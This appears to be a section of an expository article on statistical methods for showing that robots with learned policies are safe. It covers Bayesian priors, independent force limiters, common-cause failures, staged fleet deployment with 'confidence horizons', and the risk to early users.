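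The same formula applies to the cup robot. If we are 90% confident before testing that its rate of harm is at most 1 in 10,000, about 830 harmless trials support a claim of 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. If we are only 10% confident, the claim takes about 5,700 trials. If we are already 95% confident, it takes none, so the answer depends heavily on where that confidence came from.

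A failure raises the required mileage more in this method than in ordinary statistics. To show a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence that the car meets its goal, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. After a death, the worst-case prior allows that a car meeting its goal may be almost perfect. Such a car would be very unlikely to cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

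Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that trials are independent. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because a long enough run without failures lowers that confidence. Presumably the assessor begins to suspect that the trials were all alike.

### A separate limit on speed or force

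Zhao's team suggests basing the prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, since engineers can verify these by established methods. For the cup robot, one such subsystem could be a limiter that stops the arm whenever the force at a joint exceeds a fixed value, which doesn't require recognising cups or hands.

Let a be the rate per trial at which the policy makes a movement that would injure someone without the limiter, and b the probability that the limiter fails when needed. If the two are independent, the rate of injuries is

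a · b

Suppose the limiter never has to step in during 2,995 trials, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on a. A test rig then pushes the gripper against a force sensor every ten seconds. After three and a half days and 29,956 correct stops, the upper bound on b is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10 million, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same rate directly would take about 30 million trials without harm, or 57 years at one trial a minute.

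The British nuclear industry relied on a similar division in the early 1990s, when it licensed the Sizewell B reactor. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Extensive testing after licensing supported the weaker figure. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend designing the surroundings so that complex software doesn't need an extremely low failure rate.

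### A cause that defeats both

The product a · b is far too low if the same conditions can make the policy and the limiter fail together. Suppose the robot uses a camera to decide when a person is close enough for the lower force limit to apply. A tea towel over someone's hand could then make the policy move into the hand and also keep the limiter at its higher setting. If a share s of the policy's dangerous movements happen under such conditions, the injury rate is

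a · [s + (1 − s) · b]

With a and b as before and s = 1%, the rate is about 1 in 99,000, a hundred times the product. The test rig would not reveal this because it tests whether the limiter responds to force, but not with a towel covering a hand.

Showing that s is below 1% takes 299 dangerous movements by the real policy, all stopped by the limiter. If such movements occur once in 1,000 trials, collecting 299 of them takes about 299,000 trials, or seven months of running day and night. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it monitors. Retraining the cup policy could change which dangerous movements it makes, and therefore change s, even if the limiter stays the same.

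A fixed force limit measured at the joints does not rely on the shared camera, so its failures are closer to independent of the policy's than those of learned monitors such as Agia's, which look for inconsistencies in the policy's own behaviour. But it only prevents injuries caused by force, not scalds, and a limit low enough to protect a child's hand may leave the arm too weak for some household jobs.

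Industrial safety rules also rely on separate functions. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and covers functions such as protective stops and speed limits. The reliability grades for these functions, described earlier, don't measure how often a learned policy will need them. Kim and colleagues found only weak formal support for the safety of long tasks with a lot of contact.

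An arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely when its power is cut, but a humanoid without power may fall onto the person the stop was meant to protect. For a humanoid, b therefore has to include the chance that the stop itself causes an injury. In 2025, ISO was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance.

### Adding robots as harmless hours accumulate

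A manufacturer can also limit how much operation it has to justify at one time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains aircraft certification this way. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by then, whereas flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. Those tests can't show that a new type will be safe throughout its working life, but they may give enough confidence to fly a few aircraft for the first six months. Those flights then provide evidence for operating a larger fleet over the next six months.

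Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how much confidence each stage provides. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. About the other possibilities they assume nothing. If a faulty system would have survived the past T hours with probability x, the chance that the system survives another kT hours is

[P + (1 − P) · x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) · x]

The smallest value of this over all x is a guaranteed minimum, which is 94% for P = 90% and k = 5. The longest future operation that still meets the required confidence is called the confidence horizon. At 95% confidence, the horizon is a fifth as long as the past operation if P is 50%, equally long if P is 82%, and five times as long if P is 92%.

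These horizons are measured in hours of operation, so a growing fleet reaches them sooner. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year without an accident has a horizon of five more years. If a factory instead adds robots at a steady rate, total operating hours grow with the square of time. The total then reaches six times its current value after √6 ≈ 2.45 years, so the horizon is 1.45 more years.

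In one example, a manufacturer runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which reduces the horizon to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. A manufacturer of kitchen robots could use the same calculation to decide how many to sell each month.

The probability P is hard to justify for a learned policy. Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial value plausible for vehicles that do simple jobs in restricted places and have a simple, well-verified safety monitor. For cars on public roads, they use the method only for an early test period, and they assume a very low failure rate is possible rather than a perfect system. A tester who starts with 80% confidence in such a rate and requires 90% confidence of no accident could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months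 would support another 39 car-months, or just over four months for the nine cars.

A single accident would destroy all the confidence gained in this way. The method also requires that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, unless there is good evidence that the change did not make it more dangerous. A kitchen robot's use changes when it starts working in a different kind of home.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of such a change for cars that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. The cars need another 19 million miles in a second city if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no more dangerous, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. More driving in the first city may not help much. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 from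 the old setting raises confidence in its safety only from 84% to about 90%, and the gain then levels off.

### The risk to the first users

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about autonomous vehicles, argues that this kind of deployment exposes other road users to undue risk, as does releasing software updates in phases.

The confidence horizon supports the objection. Before the first hour of operation, T and kT are both zero, so the first users depend entirely on the prior. With P = 92%, the method guarantees only that the chance of an accident is at most 8%, however long the robots run. If 25 manufacturers each started with this level of confidence and were right about it, two of their robots would on average have a dangerous fault, and the first evidence of it might be an injured user. Later buyers would benefit from what the manufacturers learned, but some of the people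 at risk, such as children and visitors, would never have agreed to take part.

The talk proposes basing each stage on the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. For the cup robot, this would include the reasons for believing the force limiter works when the camera is wrong. Someone still has to judge how likely that argument is to be mistaken, but other engineers can examine it before the first robot enters a home. If the manufacturer instead put someone with a stop button in the first homes, those hours would mainly show how safe the robot is under supervision.
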